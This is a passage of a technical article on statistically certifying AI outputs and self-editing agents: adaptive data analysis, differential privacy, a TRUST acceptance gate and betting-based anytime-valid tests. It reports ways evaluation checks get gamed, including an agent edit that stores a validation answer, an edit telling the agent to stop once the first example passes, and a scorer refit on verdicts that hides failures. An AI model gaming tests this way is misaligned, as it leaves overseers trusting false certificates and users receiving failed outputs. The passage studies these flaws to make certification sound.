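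Step 3 also fails. It requires r − L_i to average zero, but training favours scorers that put the logged failures above the threshold, so L_i tends to average less than r. For the lookup table, every L_i is 0 and the error r − r̂ is always 15%. Under the bound in step 4, an error that large would have probability at most exp(−382.5).

Hoeffding's inequality holds for any one scorer picked beforehand, because few logs are misleading about that scorer. But the hospital needs the log to be accurate about the scorer trained on that log, which is a stronger requirement.

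### The luckiest of 100 scorers

Choosing a scorer by its results on the log can make its risk look too low, even if no scorer has memorised the log. Suppose the hospital has 100 scorers trained on other data and uses the log only to pick the one with the fewest failures. Each scorer has a true risk of 10% and releases 200 logged answers, and their results are independent. The number of failures per scorer averages 20, with a standard deviation of 4.2. The lowest of the 100 counts averages 10.2, so the chosen scorer appears to have a risk of about 5%, half its true risk.

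If the limit were 8%, an exact binomial test with δ = 0.05 would certify a scorer with up to 9 failures in 200. A scorer picked in advance, with a true risk of 10%, does that well 0.35% of the time. The luckiest of the 100 does so 30% of the time. The Bonferroni correction repairs this, because the hospital knows it chose from 100. The correction allows at most 4 failures, and the chance that any of the 100 passes falls below 0.1%. (Scorers that release many of the same answers share their luck, so the effect is then smaller.)

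Training does not choose from a short list, however. *Preserving Statistical Validity in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2014) gives an example that shows why counting the questions asked is not enough. An analyst has n records with d attributes each, all noise with mean zero. For each attribute, she asks whether its average in the data is above or below zero. She then adds up the attributes, flipping the sign of those whose average was below zero, and scales the total to have a standard deviation of 1. The true mean of this total is zero, but on her n records it averages √(2d/(πn)), or 0.8 when d = n. She asked only d + 1 questions, but the earlier answers could have led her to any of 2^d final questions. Statisticians call questions adaptive when they depend on the answers to earlier ones.

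The problem also arises when people see only summary scores. Dwork and colleagues point to Kaggle competitions, where entrants get a score for each model they submit and use it to adjust the next one. Kaggle's final scoring on unused data often reveals significant overfitting to the reused test set.

### What limits on information buy

Researchers in adaptive data analysis try to limit this bias without collecting fresh data for every question. *Information, Privacy and Stability in Adaptive Data Analysis* (Smith, 2017) explains that the bias in later steps is small if the earlier steps reveal little information about the data.

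*How much does your data exploration overfit?* (Russo and Zou, 2015) bounds the bias using mutual information, which measures how much knowing one quantity tells you about another on average. If the choice of a statistic shares I nats with the data, and each statistic's error has spread σ, the average bias is at most σ√(2I). A choice among 100 scorers carries at most ln 100 = 4.6 nats. With σ = 2.1 percentage points, the bound is 6.4 points, and the actual bias in the example above was 4.9. Russo and Zou suggest that an analyst could set a limit on the total information in advance and divide it among many steps.

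Like conformal risk control, this bounds only an average, but a certificate has to limit the probability of error. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) introduced max-information for that purpose. The max-information between a log and a scorer is at most k bits if learning which scorer resulted never makes any log more than 2^k times as probable as it was before. An approximate version ignores events with a small total probability c.

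Rogers, Roth and colleagues (2016), in *Max-Information, Differential Privacy, and Post-Selection Hypothesis Testing*, turned this into a correction for p-values. If the max-information is at most k bits, the operator should certify only when

p ≤ (δ − c) / 2^k.

If the chosen scorer were tested on an independent log, an unsafe scorer would get a p-value of (δ − c)/2^k or less with probability at most (δ − c)/2^k. Reusing the original log multiplies that probability by at most 2^k and adds at most c, so the result is at most δ.

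The operator still has to bound k, and can do so by counting the bits needed to write down the scorer. With k bits there are at most 2^k possible scorers, and a Bonferroni correction over all of them is valid. Khosravi and Huo's logistic regression has three features and therefore four coefficients, which take 64 bits at 16 bits each. With an observed failure rate of 3% and a limit of 5%, a sharp test would need about 9,700 released answers. For a reward model updated through a LoRA adapter with ten million 16-bit weights, the same test would need more than 20 billion. This count is an upper bound on what training took from the log. The true amount may be far smaller, but the operator would need another argument to show that.

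Differential privacy can supply one. A training procedure is ε-differentially private if replacing any one record in its data changes the probability of any result by a factor of at most exp(ε). Engineers achieve this by adding random noise. Such a procedure cannot store individual verdicts as the lookup table does, because changing one verdict would then change the scorer more than the definition allows. Anything an analyst computes from a private result, without going back to the data, is also private.

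For n independent records, Dwork and colleagues proved that the approximate max-information is at most

k = (ε²n/2 + ε√(n ln(2/c)/2)) / ln 2.

Suppose the hospital trains S_1 on its 10,000 logged answers with ε = 0.01, and sets c = 0.01. Then k is 3.1 bits, and the p-value must be below 0.0048 instead of 0.05. If S_1 releases 4,000 answers with 120 failures, it passes using the sharper p-value from *Learn then Test* but not using Hoeffding's. With ε = 0.1, k is 96 bits and no realistic result on 4,000 answers would pass. The guarantee is useful only at a strict privacy level, where changing one verdict changes the probability of getting any given scorer by about 1%. The noise needed for this level of privacy may make the scorer worse.

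Rogers and colleagues extended the link to approximate differential privacy, which permits rare exceptions and allows many more analyses for the same loss of privacy. The guarantee then depends on the order of the analyses. It holds if the approximately private analysis comes before the one with a short output. In their counterexample, the order is reversed, and the two analyses together reveal the entire dataset.

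### How many questions a holdout can bear

A holdout is data that an analyst keeps out of training and uses only for testing. Dwork and colleagues asked in 2014 how many averages an analyst can estimate from n records when each question may depend on earlier answers. The results below leave out logarithmic factors and the effect of the required accuracy.

| Questions and answers | Number of questions n records can bear |
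|---|---|
| Questions fixed in advance, exact averages | Exponential in n |
| Adaptive questions, exact averages | About n |
| Adaptive questions, independent noise on each answer | About n² |
| Adaptive questions, coordinated noise, very slow algorithm | Nearly exponential in n |

Under standard cryptographic assumptions, no fast algorithm can accurately answer much more than n² adaptive questions about n records. In the 2014 bound, the number of questions grows like n²τ⁵, where τ is the permitted error, so requiring more accuracy sharply reduces it. With 10,000 records and an error of 2 percentage points, n²τ⁵ is 0.32, so the theorem does not clearly cover even one question. Later papers tightened the bound.

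The reusable holdout of 2015 can answer more questions because it reveals less about the holdout set. The analyst has full access to a training set but can reach the holdout only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which compares the training and holdout averages for each question. If they differ by less than a slightly randomised threshold, it returns the training average, so the analyst learns only that the two are close. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout average with noise added and deducts one from a budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The number of questions can be exponential in n, provided that the number that overfit stays below roughly n².

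Dwork and colleagues compared an ordinary holdout with Thresholdout, using 10,000 training records and 10,000 holdout records. Each record had 10,000 attributes and a label chosen by coin flip, so no classifier could have a true accuracy above 50%. The simulated analyst selected attributes whose correlation with the label had the same sign in both sets, and combined 500 of them into a classifier. Measured accuracy on the ordinary holdout was over 63%, while Thresholdout's estimates stayed close to the true accuracy. In a second run, 20 attributes were weakly correlated with the label, and the analyst still found a good classifier using Thresholdout. The experiment used less noise than the theorem requires, so it shows that Thresholdout can work at settings the proof does not cover.

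None of this makes the log in the hospital's loop usable for certification, because the training run has already used every verdict in it. The hospital would need a separate set of questions that nobody trains on, say 10,000 with reference answers. Each week the new policy answers them, the new scorer rates the answers, and the training team learns only whether the pair passed. The hospital retires the set after refusing three certificates, so fewer than 24,000 sequences of passes and refusals are possible over a year. If each test uses a p-value limit of about four in a hundred million, the chance of issuing any false certificate in those 52 weeks is below 5%, by Dwork and colleagues' counting argument. A result of 120 failures in 4,000 released answers meets that limit. The hospital can never use the 10,000 questions to improve the model, and the certificates are valid only while doctors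 keep asking questions of the same kind.

### TRUST and the self-editing agent

*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees* (Gao, Qi and Cui, 2026) applies some of these ideas to an agent that revises itself. The agent consists of a language model and a harness, which is made up of the prompts, memory, rules for selecting context, and workflow around the model. A proposer suggests one edit to the harness at a time. An acceptance gate then decides whether to keep the edit, unlike the hospital's gate, which releases answers. The tests draw on a fixed pool of tasks, and the proposer learns from earlier results on that pool, so the agent may overfit to it.

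The common rule, a greedy gate, accepts any edit that raises the score on the validation tasks. Chance alone can make it accept a bad edit. In one round on programming problems, an edit added an instruction for the agent to stop once its program would pass the first example in the problem statement. Among 40 validation problems, 4 improved, 2 got worse and 34 stayed the same, so the average score rose from 60.5% to 64.5% and the gate accepted the edit. On 300 unseen problems, the score fell from 75.1% to 67.0%.

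Gao and colleagues' alternative, TRUST, controls the false evolution rate, the expected share of accepted edits that make the agent worse by at least a chosen tolerance. In the main experiments, the tolerance is 10 percentage points and the limit on the rate is 30%. For each edit, the null hypothesis is that the new agent is at least 10 points worse than the current one.

1. TRUST sets a level a for the test from what remains of the 30% budget. By default the first of 30 tests gets 0.01. A language model judges how promising the edit looks and can raise or lower the level, but it must do so before validation starts.
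2. Both versions of the agent attempt a randomly drawn task. TRUST rescales the difference in their scores to a number Y between 0 and 1, where 0.5 is a tie.
3. Evidence starts at 1. After each task, TRUST multiplies it by 1 + η(Y − u)/u, where η is a bet fixed before the result. On an unused task, u is 0.45, the average Y for an agent exactly 10 points worse. With η = 0.5, a clear win multiplies the evidence by 1.61, a tie by 1.06 and a clear loss by 0.5.
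4. If the evidence reaches 1/a, TRUST accepts the edit. If it has not done so after 40 tasks, TRUST keeps the old harness.

For an edit that is truly 10 points worse, the expected evidence never exceeds 1, so the chance of reaching 1/a is at most a. Reusing tasks could invalidate this argument, so TRUST adds an overlap correction that raises u to 0.45 + ζβ, where ζ is the probability that the gate used the next task in an earlier round and β is an allowance for bias. With 40 tasks drawn per round from a pool of 200, ζ averages 20% in the second round and 89% by the eleventh.

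Gao and colleagues used three benchmarks: HotpotQA (questions that require facts from several Wikipedia articles), DROP (reading and simple arithmetic), and APPS (programming problems). They ran each benchmark with two models, DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Qwen-3.8-Flash, for 30 rounds and five random seeds. They planted weaknesses in the starting harness so that there was something to repair, and measured results on 300 separate test tasks.

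On average, 45.59% of the edits that the greedy gate accepted failed to improve the test score, compared with 2.78% for TRUST. This count is stricter than the theorem's because it includes ties and small losses as well as losses of 10 points. TRUST also ended with a slightly larger average gain, 24.8 points against 23.6, although it accepted only 11% to 21% of the edits that would have helped.

The reported standard errors imply that the entire 2.78% came from two of the 30 runs. PACE, a rival gate that tests each edit separately and has no budget across rounds, did better on this measure, at 1.1%, with an average gain of 22.4 points. Most of the improvement over the greedy gate therefore seems to come from requiring any statistical evidence. The evidence for the overlap correction is weaker. On HotpotQA with DeepSeek, the share of accepted edits that failed to help was 23% with β = 0, 10%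 with β = 0.01 and zero with β = 0.03. With only five seeds, however, the standard errors on the first two figures were 15 and 10 points. The average gain also fell from 11.6 points at β = 0.01 to 7.1 at β = 0.03.

The proof that the false evolution rate stays below 30% assumes that β is large enough. Tasks the gate has never used still follow their original distribution, so they need no correction. For reused tasks, Gao and colleagues assume that the average Y is at most 0.45 + β for an edit that is truly at least 10 points worse. They offer no way to estimate β from data. Because of the rescaling, their setting of β = 0.01 allows for only 2 percentage points of bias in the score.

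Their own stress test ran the greedy gate on HotpotQA, with the same 20 questions used to propose and judge edits. After ten rounds, the validation score had risen by 24.4 points, while the test score was 2.2 points below its starting level. One accepted edit stored a validation question about a Lady Gaga remix album along with its correct answer, much like the lookup table, and the agent then answered that question correctly. On 100 test questions, the same edit made 13 worse and none better, and the average score fell by 6.55 points. Reuse made this edit look better than it was by more than three times the 2-point allowance, so 2 points looks like a small allowance when an agent can store answers. This does not refute the theorem, because the stress test reused questions more heavily than the main experiments did and the formal assumption concerns only edits that lose at least 10 points.

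TRUST never changes the model's weights. Its proposer makes one edit at a time, using feedback on earlier tasks, whereas a LoRA run fits millions of weights directly to the logged answers and verdicts. The experiments don't show what β such a run would need. The false evolution rate also compares each version only with the one before it, so an agent could stay within the 30% limit while far more than 5% of its released answers fail.

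## Predictability: what must be fixed before each verdict

With the lookup table, the luckiest of 100 scorers and the agent's stored quiz answer, a verdict helped decide how the test would count that same verdict. A test avoids this if every rule it applies to an output is fixed before the verdict on that output arrives. Such rules are called predictable, and predictability is the condition in the last step of Khosravi and Huo's argument against post-hoc tests. It lets the policy and the scorer change after every round, which Hoeffding's proof did not allow.

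### One round on a timeline

*Game-Theoretic Statistics and Safe Anytime-Valid Inference* (Ramdas, Grünwald and colleagues, 2022) gives the standard definitions. A filtration is a sequence of collections of events, F_0, F_1, F_2 and so on, each containing the one before. An event belongs to F_t if someone with the full record through round t can tell whether it happened. For the hospital, that record holds the prompts, outputs, scores and verdicts of the first t rounds, the weights of both models, and any random numbers the software has drawn. Here, the tester and the training run share this record.

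A sequence of quantities is adapted if, for every t, F_t determines the value of the t-th quantity, and predictable if F_{t−1} already determines it. Every predictable sequence is adapted, but the converse is often false.

| Moment | What becomes known | Status in round t |
|---|---|---|
| Before the prompt arrives | Policy π_t, score map S_t, list of candidate thresholds, threshold in use, bet λ_t | Predictable |
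| The policy answers | Prompt, output, the output's score, release decision | Adapted only |
| The verifier reports | Verdict V_t, running evidence E_t | Adapted only |
| The training step runs | π_{t+1} and S_{t+1} | Predictable for round t + 1 |

A value is predictable for a round if the record before that round determines it, even if nobody could have forecast it earlier. Nobody can say in March which weights a LoRA run will produce in June, but those weights are predictable for every round that starts after the hospital installs them. A bet that depends on a coin toss is also predictable if the toss comes before the round and its result goes into the record.

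### A test made of bets

The test that uses this condition comes from *Estimating means of bounded random variables by betting* (Waudby-Smith and Ramdas, 2020). *Active, anytime-valid risk controlling prediction sets* (Xu, Karampatziakis and Mineiro, 2024) applied it to risk control, and Khosravi and Huo adapted it to the outputs that a gate releases.

As in TRUST, the evidence grows through bets. A tester starts with one dollar and wants to show that a threshold q is safe. In each round, she bets part of her money that the next output released at q will pass. The odds make the bet fair if released outputs fail at a rate of exactly α. If they fail more often, she loses money on average, so a large fortune is evidence that the failure rate is at most α.

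Let A_t(q) be the release decision, 1 or 0, that a gate at q would make. The increment for round t is

X_t(q) = A_t(q)((1 − V_t) − α).

(X_t without a threshold still means the prompt.) The increment is −α for a released pass, 1 − α for a released failure, and 0 if a gate at q would withhold the output. The tester picks a bet λ_t between 0 and 1/(1 − α), and her money after t rounds is

E_t = (1 − λ_1 X_1(q)) × (1 − λ_2 X_2(q)) × … × (1 − λ_t X_t(q)), with E_0 = 1.

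So a pass multiplies the evidence by 1 + λ_t α, a failure multiplies it by 1 − λ_t(1 − α), and a withheld output leaves it unchanged. For the hospital, with α = 5% and a constant bet of 0.2, a pass multiplies the evidence by 1.01 and a failure by 0.81. After the log's 4,000 released answers, including 120 failures, the evidence is 1.01^3880 × 0.81^120, or about 600,000. On the same log, Hoeffding's inequality gave p = 0.041.

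At the largest bet allowed, 1/0.95, each pass multiplies the evidence by 1/0.95, and a single failure reduces it to zero permanently. The evidence exceeds 20 after 59 passes in a row, the same number of answers that the hospital needed for a certificate from a fixed sample. Ramdas and colleagues call making the maximum bet "betting the farm" and advise against it, and Khosravi and Huo limit the bet to half the maximum.

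The best bet depends on the true failure rate, which the tester does not know. She can estimate it from earlier rounds and bet accordingly. She can also split her dollar equally among, say, ten constant bets at the start. Her evidence is then the average of what the ten bets earn, so it is at least a tenth of what the best one earns. But she may not report only the best bet after reading the whole log.

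### The proof, one line at a time

Call q unsafe in round t if

E[X_t(q) | F_{t−1}] ≥ 0.

The left side is the average increment given everything known before the round. It is non-negative when the probability of releasing a failed output is at least α times the probability of releasing any output, which means that the selective risk at q is at least α. The null hypothesis is that q is unsafe in every round, where unsafe means a risk of α or more. Below, X_t stands for X_t(q).

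1. By definition, E_t = E_{t−1}(1 − λ_t X_t).
2. Take the average given F_{t−1}. The record already settles E_{t−1}, so it comes outside: E[E_t | F_{t−1}] = E_{t−1} · E[1 − λ_t X_t | F_{t−1}].
3. The bet comes outside as well: E[E_t | F_{t−1}] = E_{t−1}(1 − λ_t · E[X_t | F_{t−1}]). **This line requires a predictable bet.** If λ_t depended on the verdict, the average of the product λ_t X_t would not be λ_t times the average of X_t.
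4. The null hypothesis says that E[X_t | F_{t−1}] ≥ 0, and λ_t is never negative, so E[E_t | F_{t−1}] ≤ E_{t−1}. **This line requires a predictable score map.** The hypothesis is about the gate that S_t defines before the round. If the tester works out A_t(q) with a map that has learned from V_t, the increment in her product is a different quantity, and its average may be negative even when the gate is unsafe.
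5. The worst factor, 1 − λ_t(1 − α), is not negative, because λ_t is at most 1/(1 − α).

So E_t is a supermartingale, meaning that its expected next value, given the past, is at most its present value. It is also non-negative and starts at 1.

Xu and colleagues give the same reason for line 3. They assume the data are independent draws from one source, so line 4 follows from independence. Khosravi and Huo drop that assumption and condition on the past. The policy can then change between rounds, because the proof handles one round at a time and F_{t−1} includes the weights in use. Step 2 of Hoeffding's proof, by contrast, had to split all n factors at once.

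### Ville's inequality

The French mathematician Jean Ville showed in 1939 that a non-negative supermartingale that starts at 1 satisfies

P(E_t ≥ 1/δ at some time t) ≤ δ.

The proof applies Markov's inequality to a tester who stops betting as soon as her money reaches 1/δ. A bet of zero from then on is still predictable, so her money is still a supermartingale, and its mean after T rounds is at most 1. By Markov's inequality, the probability that it has reached 1/δ by round T is at most δ. This bound holds for every T, so it also holds for the whole run.

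With δ = 0.05, evidence of 20 is enough to reject the claim that q was unsafe in every round. The hospital may check the evidence after each answer and stop whenever it likes, which would have invalidated the Hoeffding p-value. Tests that allow this are called anytime-valid. The hospital may even choose the stopping time in hindsight. Ramdas, Ruf and colleagues (2020) proved in *Admissible anytime-valid sequential inference must rely on nonnegative martingales* that a limit on the chance of ever making a false claim is equivalent to the same limit on the chance of a false claim at any time chosen afterwards. If the evidence was 25 last Tuesday and is 3 today, the rejection still counts.

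Processes like E_t belong to a wider class called e-processes. An e-process starts at 1, and if the null hypothesis is true, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when one stops. Ville's inequality holds for all e-processes.

### A false certificate in 26 passes

Suppose α is 20%, the gate at threshold q releases everything, and 30% of the outputs fail. The tester bets 0.625 in every round, which is Khosravi and Huo's limit for this α. A pass multiplies the evidence by 1.125 and a failure halves it. The average factor is 0.7 × 1.125 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.9375, so the expected evidence shrinks by about 6% per round. The probability that the evidence ever reaches 20 is below 1 in 2,000, far less than the 5% bound from Ville's inequality.

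Suppose the operator swaps two steps in the loop, refitting the scorer on V_t before scoring the output again and counting the round. Suppose also that the refitted scorer gives a score above q to every output that has just failed. The program then records each failure as an output that the gate would have withheld. Failures no longer change the evidence, while each pass still multiplies it by 1.125. The evidence reaches 19.0 after 25 passes and 21.4 after 26. At a pass rate of 70%, 26 passes take about 37 rounds.

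The test is now certain to approve this unsafe threshold eventually, although its error rate should be at most 5%. Meanwhile, users have received all the failed outputs, and the next output will fail with probability 30% because the scorer has no verdict on a new prompt to learn from. The error is in line 4. A proper count has an average increment of 0.3 − 0.2 = 0.1, but the tester's average increment is 0.7 × (−0.2) = −0.14.

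A milder betting rule only delays the result. In Khosravi and Huo's algorithm, the bet is proportional to the average margin seen so far, and at this α it never exceeds 0.3125. Reaching 20 would then take about 50 passes, or some 70 rounds.

A bet that depends on the verdict causes the same problem with a frozen scorer, though the error is now in line 3. If the tester bets 0.625 when the output passes and nothing when it fails, passes multiply the evidence by 1.125 and failures leave it unchanged, as before.

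A real refit would hide only some of the failures, but with small enough bets, the evidence is still certain to reach 20 eventually if the failure rate among the outputs counted as released is below α. In this example, hiding half of the failures is enough, because it leaves 15 failures among 85 counted outputs, or 17.6%. The break-even point is hiding 5 of every 12 failures.

Khosravi and Huo's algorithm prevents this by scoring the output before the verdict arrives, updating the evidence from that stored score, and training the policy and the scorer in the last line of the loop. An engineer who moved that line up and recomputed the scores would create the fault above without changing any formula.

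### What has to be predictable

The evidence E_t has to be adapted, since it depends on V_t, and Khosravi and Huo correctly treat it as adapted in their formal proposition. But they also write that a valid certificate needs a predictable test statistic, which, taken literally, would make the test useless. If F_{t−1} determined E_t, then E_t would equal its average given F_{t−1}, which is at most E_{t−1} under the null hypothesis. The evidence could then never rise, however well the outputs did.

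The policy, the score map, the list of thresholds and the bet all go into the statistic and must be predictable. The threshold in use must also be predictable, so the operator may choose it from past verdicts but not from the current one.

The score map is predictable, but the score is not, because it depends on the current prompt and output. A good score is also strongly related to the verdict, which is harmless because the same map applies to the next output in the same way. However, the score must not depend on the verdict through training or a later correction.

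The bet has to meet a stricter condition than the score, because it may not depend even on the current prompt. Suppose α is 20% and the released answers are split evenly between easy questions, where 10% of answers fail, and hard ones, where 50% fail. The overall risk is then 30%, which is above α. A tester who bets 0.625 on easy questions and nothing on hard ones will still typically see her wealth reach 20 after about 80 easy answers. That is good evidence that a gate releasing only easy answers would keep the risk below 20%, but the gate in use also releases hard ones.

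An engineer can check predictability in software by replacing the prompt, output and verdict of any logged round with others and rerunning the program up to the start of that round. The policy, score map, thresholds and bet should be the same as before. The engineer then restores the original prompt and output and flips only the verdict, which should not change the score.

### Hard cases

Scores can be normalised within a batch if the ranking uses no verdicts, but the whole batch then counts as one round. Suppose that the hospital answers 100 questions at once, ranks the answers by raw score and releases the best 40. Each answer's rank depends on the other 99, so the tester makes one bet before the batch and uses the average of the batch's 100 increments.

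Multiplying in the answers one at a time can go wrong, because answers in a batch may fail together. Suppose α = 20% and a batch has two answers that always get the same verdict and fail 20% of the time. At a bet of 0.625, using the average increment gives an expected factor of 0.8 × 1.125 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 1, which is correct when the failure rate is exactly α. Using two separate factors gives 0.8 × 1.125² + 0.2 × 0.5² = 1.0625, so the expected evidence grows by 6.25% per batch for a threshold that counts as unsafe. Normalising the rewards instead of the raw scores is worse, because the rewards contain the verdicts.

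The hospital may use the log of past verdicts to choose the gate's next threshold. But if it also uses the log to choose which threshold's evidence to report, it must account for the other thresholds it tested. It can do this by listing the thresholds in advance, keeping separate evidence for each, and applying the Bonferroni correction. With 15 thresholds and δ = 0.05, the evidence for any one of them must then reach 300 instead of 20.

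Late verdicts can bias the evidence. A pharmacist might approve correct answers within a day but spend a week on doubtful ones. If the hospital updates the evidence in the order in which verdicts arrive, the first week's count contains only passes, and 26 of them can certify the unsafe threshold in the example above, even though the scorer hasn't changed. The hospital should process answers in their original order and wait for missing verdicts. The batch checking that Khosravi and Huo allow is safe if the program updates the evidence only after the batch is complete and the scorer trains only on verified examples.

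Scoring old outputs with the final scorer repeats the 26-pass error across the whole log. In round 1, for example, the test would use a score map that V_1 helped to train.

Suppose the hospital stored each score when the gate used it, along with the verdicts and their order, but never ran a test. In June it runs the March log through the betting program one round at a time, in the original order, and the program computes each bet from earlier rounds only. This produces the same evidence that a live test would have produced in March, and Ville's inequality applies in the same way, because predictability depends on what information a quantity uses, not on when it is calculated.

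A sequential test replayed on a log is valid for the rounds in that log, provided the hospital did not tune the betting rule, the thresholds or δ on it. This narrows Khosravi and Huo's claim that a sequential test run after the fact is invalid.

The order of the rounds also matters, because the score in round 500 comes from a scorer that trained on earlier verdicts, including V_5. If a shuffled replay puts round 500 before round 5, that score may contain information about V_5 before the replay reaches round 5.

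### How far the condition is necessary

So far the argument shows that predictable bets and score maps are sufficient to control the chance of wrongly rejecting the null hypothesis. Ramdas and colleagues' 2020 paper comes close to a converse. They call an anytime-valid test admissible if no other valid test always rejects at least as early and sometimes earlier. For a null hypothesis that specifies a single probability distribution, they proved that every admissible test rejects when some non-negative martingale reaches 1/δ. (A martingale is a supermartingale whose expected next value equals its present value.)

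To find that martingale, take any valid test and define

M_t = P(the test ever rejects | F_t) / P(the test ever rejects),

with both probabilities calculated under the null hypothesis. M_t starts at 1. It is a martingale because the expected value of a future probability, given what is known now, is the present probability. Once the test rejects, the numerator is 1. The denominator is at most δ because the test is valid, so M_t is then at least 1/δ. A new test that rejects when M_t reaches 1/δ is therefore valid by Ville's inequality and never slower than the original. The idea goes back to Ville himself, as *Gaussian-efficient testing by betting on the mean of bounded data* (2026) points out.

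For example, a test based on the hospital's minimum of 59 answers rejects if the first 59 released answers all pass. At a failure rate of exactly 5%, the probability of that is 0.95^59, or 4.85%. After k passes, the probability has risen to 0.95^(59−k), so M_t is (1/0.95)^k. Making the largest possible bet in every round gives the same evidence, so this is a betting test even though it isn't described as one.

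The bets in such a martingale must also be predictable, because each of its factors averages 1 given the past. A released answer can only pass or fail, so at a failure rate of exactly α, the factor must be 1 + λα for a pass and 1 − λ(1 − α) for a failure, for some λ determined by the past record. Xu and colleagues cite the broader result that products of this form make up all the admissible e-processes for the mean of a bounded quantity.

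The hypothesis that a gate is unsafe covers many probability distributions, since the risk could be 6% or 60% and could change from round to round. For such a hypothesis, Ramdas and colleagues proved, under a technical condition, that an admissible e-process is always the lowest of a family of martingales, one for each distribution. But the lowest of such a family is not always admissible. In their example, the lower of two martingales is a valid e-process, but a single martingale beats it.

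Khosravi and Huo go further and say that any method with a guarantee at all times must reduce to a supermartingale. The theorem implies only that, for any such method, some martingale method does at least as well. For example, a hospital could run a fixed-sample test on new data every month, with δ/2 for the first month, δ/4 for the second, and so on. It would keep its total chance of a false certificate over an unlimited number of months to at most δ without computing a martingale.

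The theorem also applies only to guarantees that hold no matter when one stops. Learn then Test, conformal risk control and the long-run method of Lee and colleagues give other kinds of guarantee, so the theorem does not cover them. Ramdas and colleagues leave open what changes if the number of rounds has a fixed limit.

Some anytime-valid methods don't require the operator to place bets. Hultberg, Zachariah and Ribeiro (2026), in *Anytime-Valid Conformal Risk Control*, study prediction sets whose calibration data keep growing. After each new case, their method uses all n cases to pick the smallest sets whose observed risk is at most α − γ_n, where γ_n is a safety margin given by an explicit formula. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true risk stays at or below α at every sample size. The margin shrinks roughly like √(log log n / n), and they prove that no faster-shrinking margin would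 work.

In this method, the threshold at each n depends on every verdict so far and still applies to the old cases, which would be invalid in the betting test without a correction. It is valid here because the cases are independent draws from one source and the loss never rises as the sets grow. The proof therefore has to control the observed risk at only one threshold, which does not depend on the data. The first condition would fail if the scorer trained on the same verdicts, and the second fails for selective risk.

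## The tester's information and the optimiser's information

So far the tester and the training run have shared one record. In a hospital, testing and training are more likely to be handled by separate teams with separate logs, and the training team may hold data that the tester never sees, such as a pharmacist's early comments, results on a development set, or a trial run of tomorrow's questions. The filtration F_t has to contain everything that has influenced the policy or the scorer, whoever holds it. Otherwise a score map can look predictable in the tester's log even though the verdict helped to shape it.

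### A verdict that arrived early

In the earlier example, the gate has α = 20% and 30% of outputs fail. Suppose the tester measures the gate's risk on a queue of test questions that the training team should never see. A colleague runs the policy and the verifier on the same queue and saves the results in a shared folder of training data. The scorer then trains on that folder and gives every failed answer a score above q.

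The tester then follows the rules, fixing each bet and storing each score before she asks for the verdict. The policy repeats its answers from the night before, the gate withholds all the failures, and with a bet of 0.625 the evidence exceeds 20 after 26 passing verdicts. The policy's answers to new questions still fail 30% of the time. If an engineer flipped a verdict in the tester's log and reran the tester's program, the score would not change, because the program never accesses the folder.

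Her arithmetic is correct too. The gate did withhold every failure in the queue, so the evidence is right about the queue. But it doesn't show how the gate will perform on new questions, because the optimiser had already used the answers to the old ones. The test therefore requires each verdict to be new to the optimiser. When the operator fixes the policy and the scorer for a round, neither may contain information from that round's verdict, even indirectly. Khosravi and Huo's wording allows for this, since they require predictability with respect to the record that drives the optimiser.

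### What a tester with less information can claim

Write G_t for the tester's record after round t and F_t for the full record. The two are nested if everything in G_t is also in F_t. The tower property links averages taken in nested records:

E[Y | G_{t−1}] = E[ E[Y | F_{t−1}] | G_{t−1} ].

In words, the best forecast from the smaller record is the average of the forecasts that someone with the larger record might make. It follows that a test that is valid in the full record is also valid for the tester:

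1. Validity in the full record means that E[E_t | F_{t−1}] ≤ E_{t−1}.
2. Average both sides given G_{t−1}. By the tower property, the left side becomes E[E_t | G_{t−1}].
3. The right side stays E_{t−1}, provided that the tester can compute it from G_{t−1}.

For step 3 she needs each round's release decision at q, verdict and bet, but not the prompt, the answer or the weights. The hospital could send an outside auditor one column of release decisions and one of verdicts, with no patient data, and the auditor's evidence would be valid as long as the verdicts were new in the full record.

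### A coin that the tester has not seen

The converse fails. Suppose the evidence is 1 at the start and 1 after the first round. After the second round it is 0 if a fair coin lands tails and 2 if it lands heads. The tester sees the coin only in round 2, so her expected evidence is 1 whatever stopping rule she uses. Now suppose the optimiser's record includes the coin's result after round 1. On tails, the training program ends the test after round 1, when the evidence is 1. On heads, it lets the test continue through round 2, when the evidence is 2. The expected evidence at the stop is ½ × 1 + ½ × 2 = 1.5.

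This can happen without any intent to cheat. A program that ends an evaluation early whenever its own validation loss gets worse uses this kind of stopping rule.

A single certificate remains valid no matter who decides when to stop, because Ville's inequality covers the whole path of the evidence. In the example, the evidence reaches 2 with probability ½, which is exactly the limit for δ = ½.

The tester cannot validly carry her evidence from one test into the next. Suppose she runs a series of these tests and multiplies the results. Each heads doubles her evidence and each tails leaves it unchanged, so it can never fall. It passes the threshold of 20 at the fifth heads, which takes ten tests on average, so she is certain to issue a false certificate eventually.

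Averaging over parallel tests fails as well. Here the average settles near 1.5 instead of 1, and it can be higher with longer tests. Choe and Ramdas (2024) note in *Combining Evidence Across Filtrations* that the expected peak of valid evidence can grow without limit even when the null hypothesis is true. Someone able to stop every test at its peak could then push the average past any threshold.

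Wang, Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Anytime-valid FDR control with the stopped e-BH procedure*, build a similar case from two streams of coin tosses, where the second stream shows each toss of the first one step early. A gambler on the first stream can therefore take the second bet only if it will win, which makes the expected evidence 1.25. The e-BH procedure pools evidence from many tests to control the false discovery rate, the expected share of false claims among all claims made. With such a leak, this rate can exceed its target by a factor of up to 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/G for G tests, which is 3.3 for the 15 thresholds that Khosravi and Huo use. Khosravi and Huo's method avoids this problem because it applies a Bonferroni correction, which depends only on the chance of crossing a level.

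Wang and colleagues also give a condition that rules out the leak. The new outcomes in all streams must be independent of everything recorded earlier in any stream, given the current inputs. These inputs may depend on the past and can include the current weights, so an update between rounds does not break the condition, but a verdict that reached the optimiser early does.

### Two risks for the same answer

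What counts as "safe" can also depend on which records someone has. Suppose that the hospital installs a new version before every answer, releases every answer and limits the failure rate to 10%. Half of the updates produce answers that never fail, and the other half produce answers that fail 18% of the time. The training team can identify the bad updates from its validation results, but the tester can't identify them from its log.

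Given only the tester's record, each answer fails with probability 9%, so the gate is safe in every round. With the best constant bet, about 0.11, her evidence typically reaches 20 after about 5,200 answers. Given the full record, the gate is safe in half of the rounds and far over the limit in the rest.

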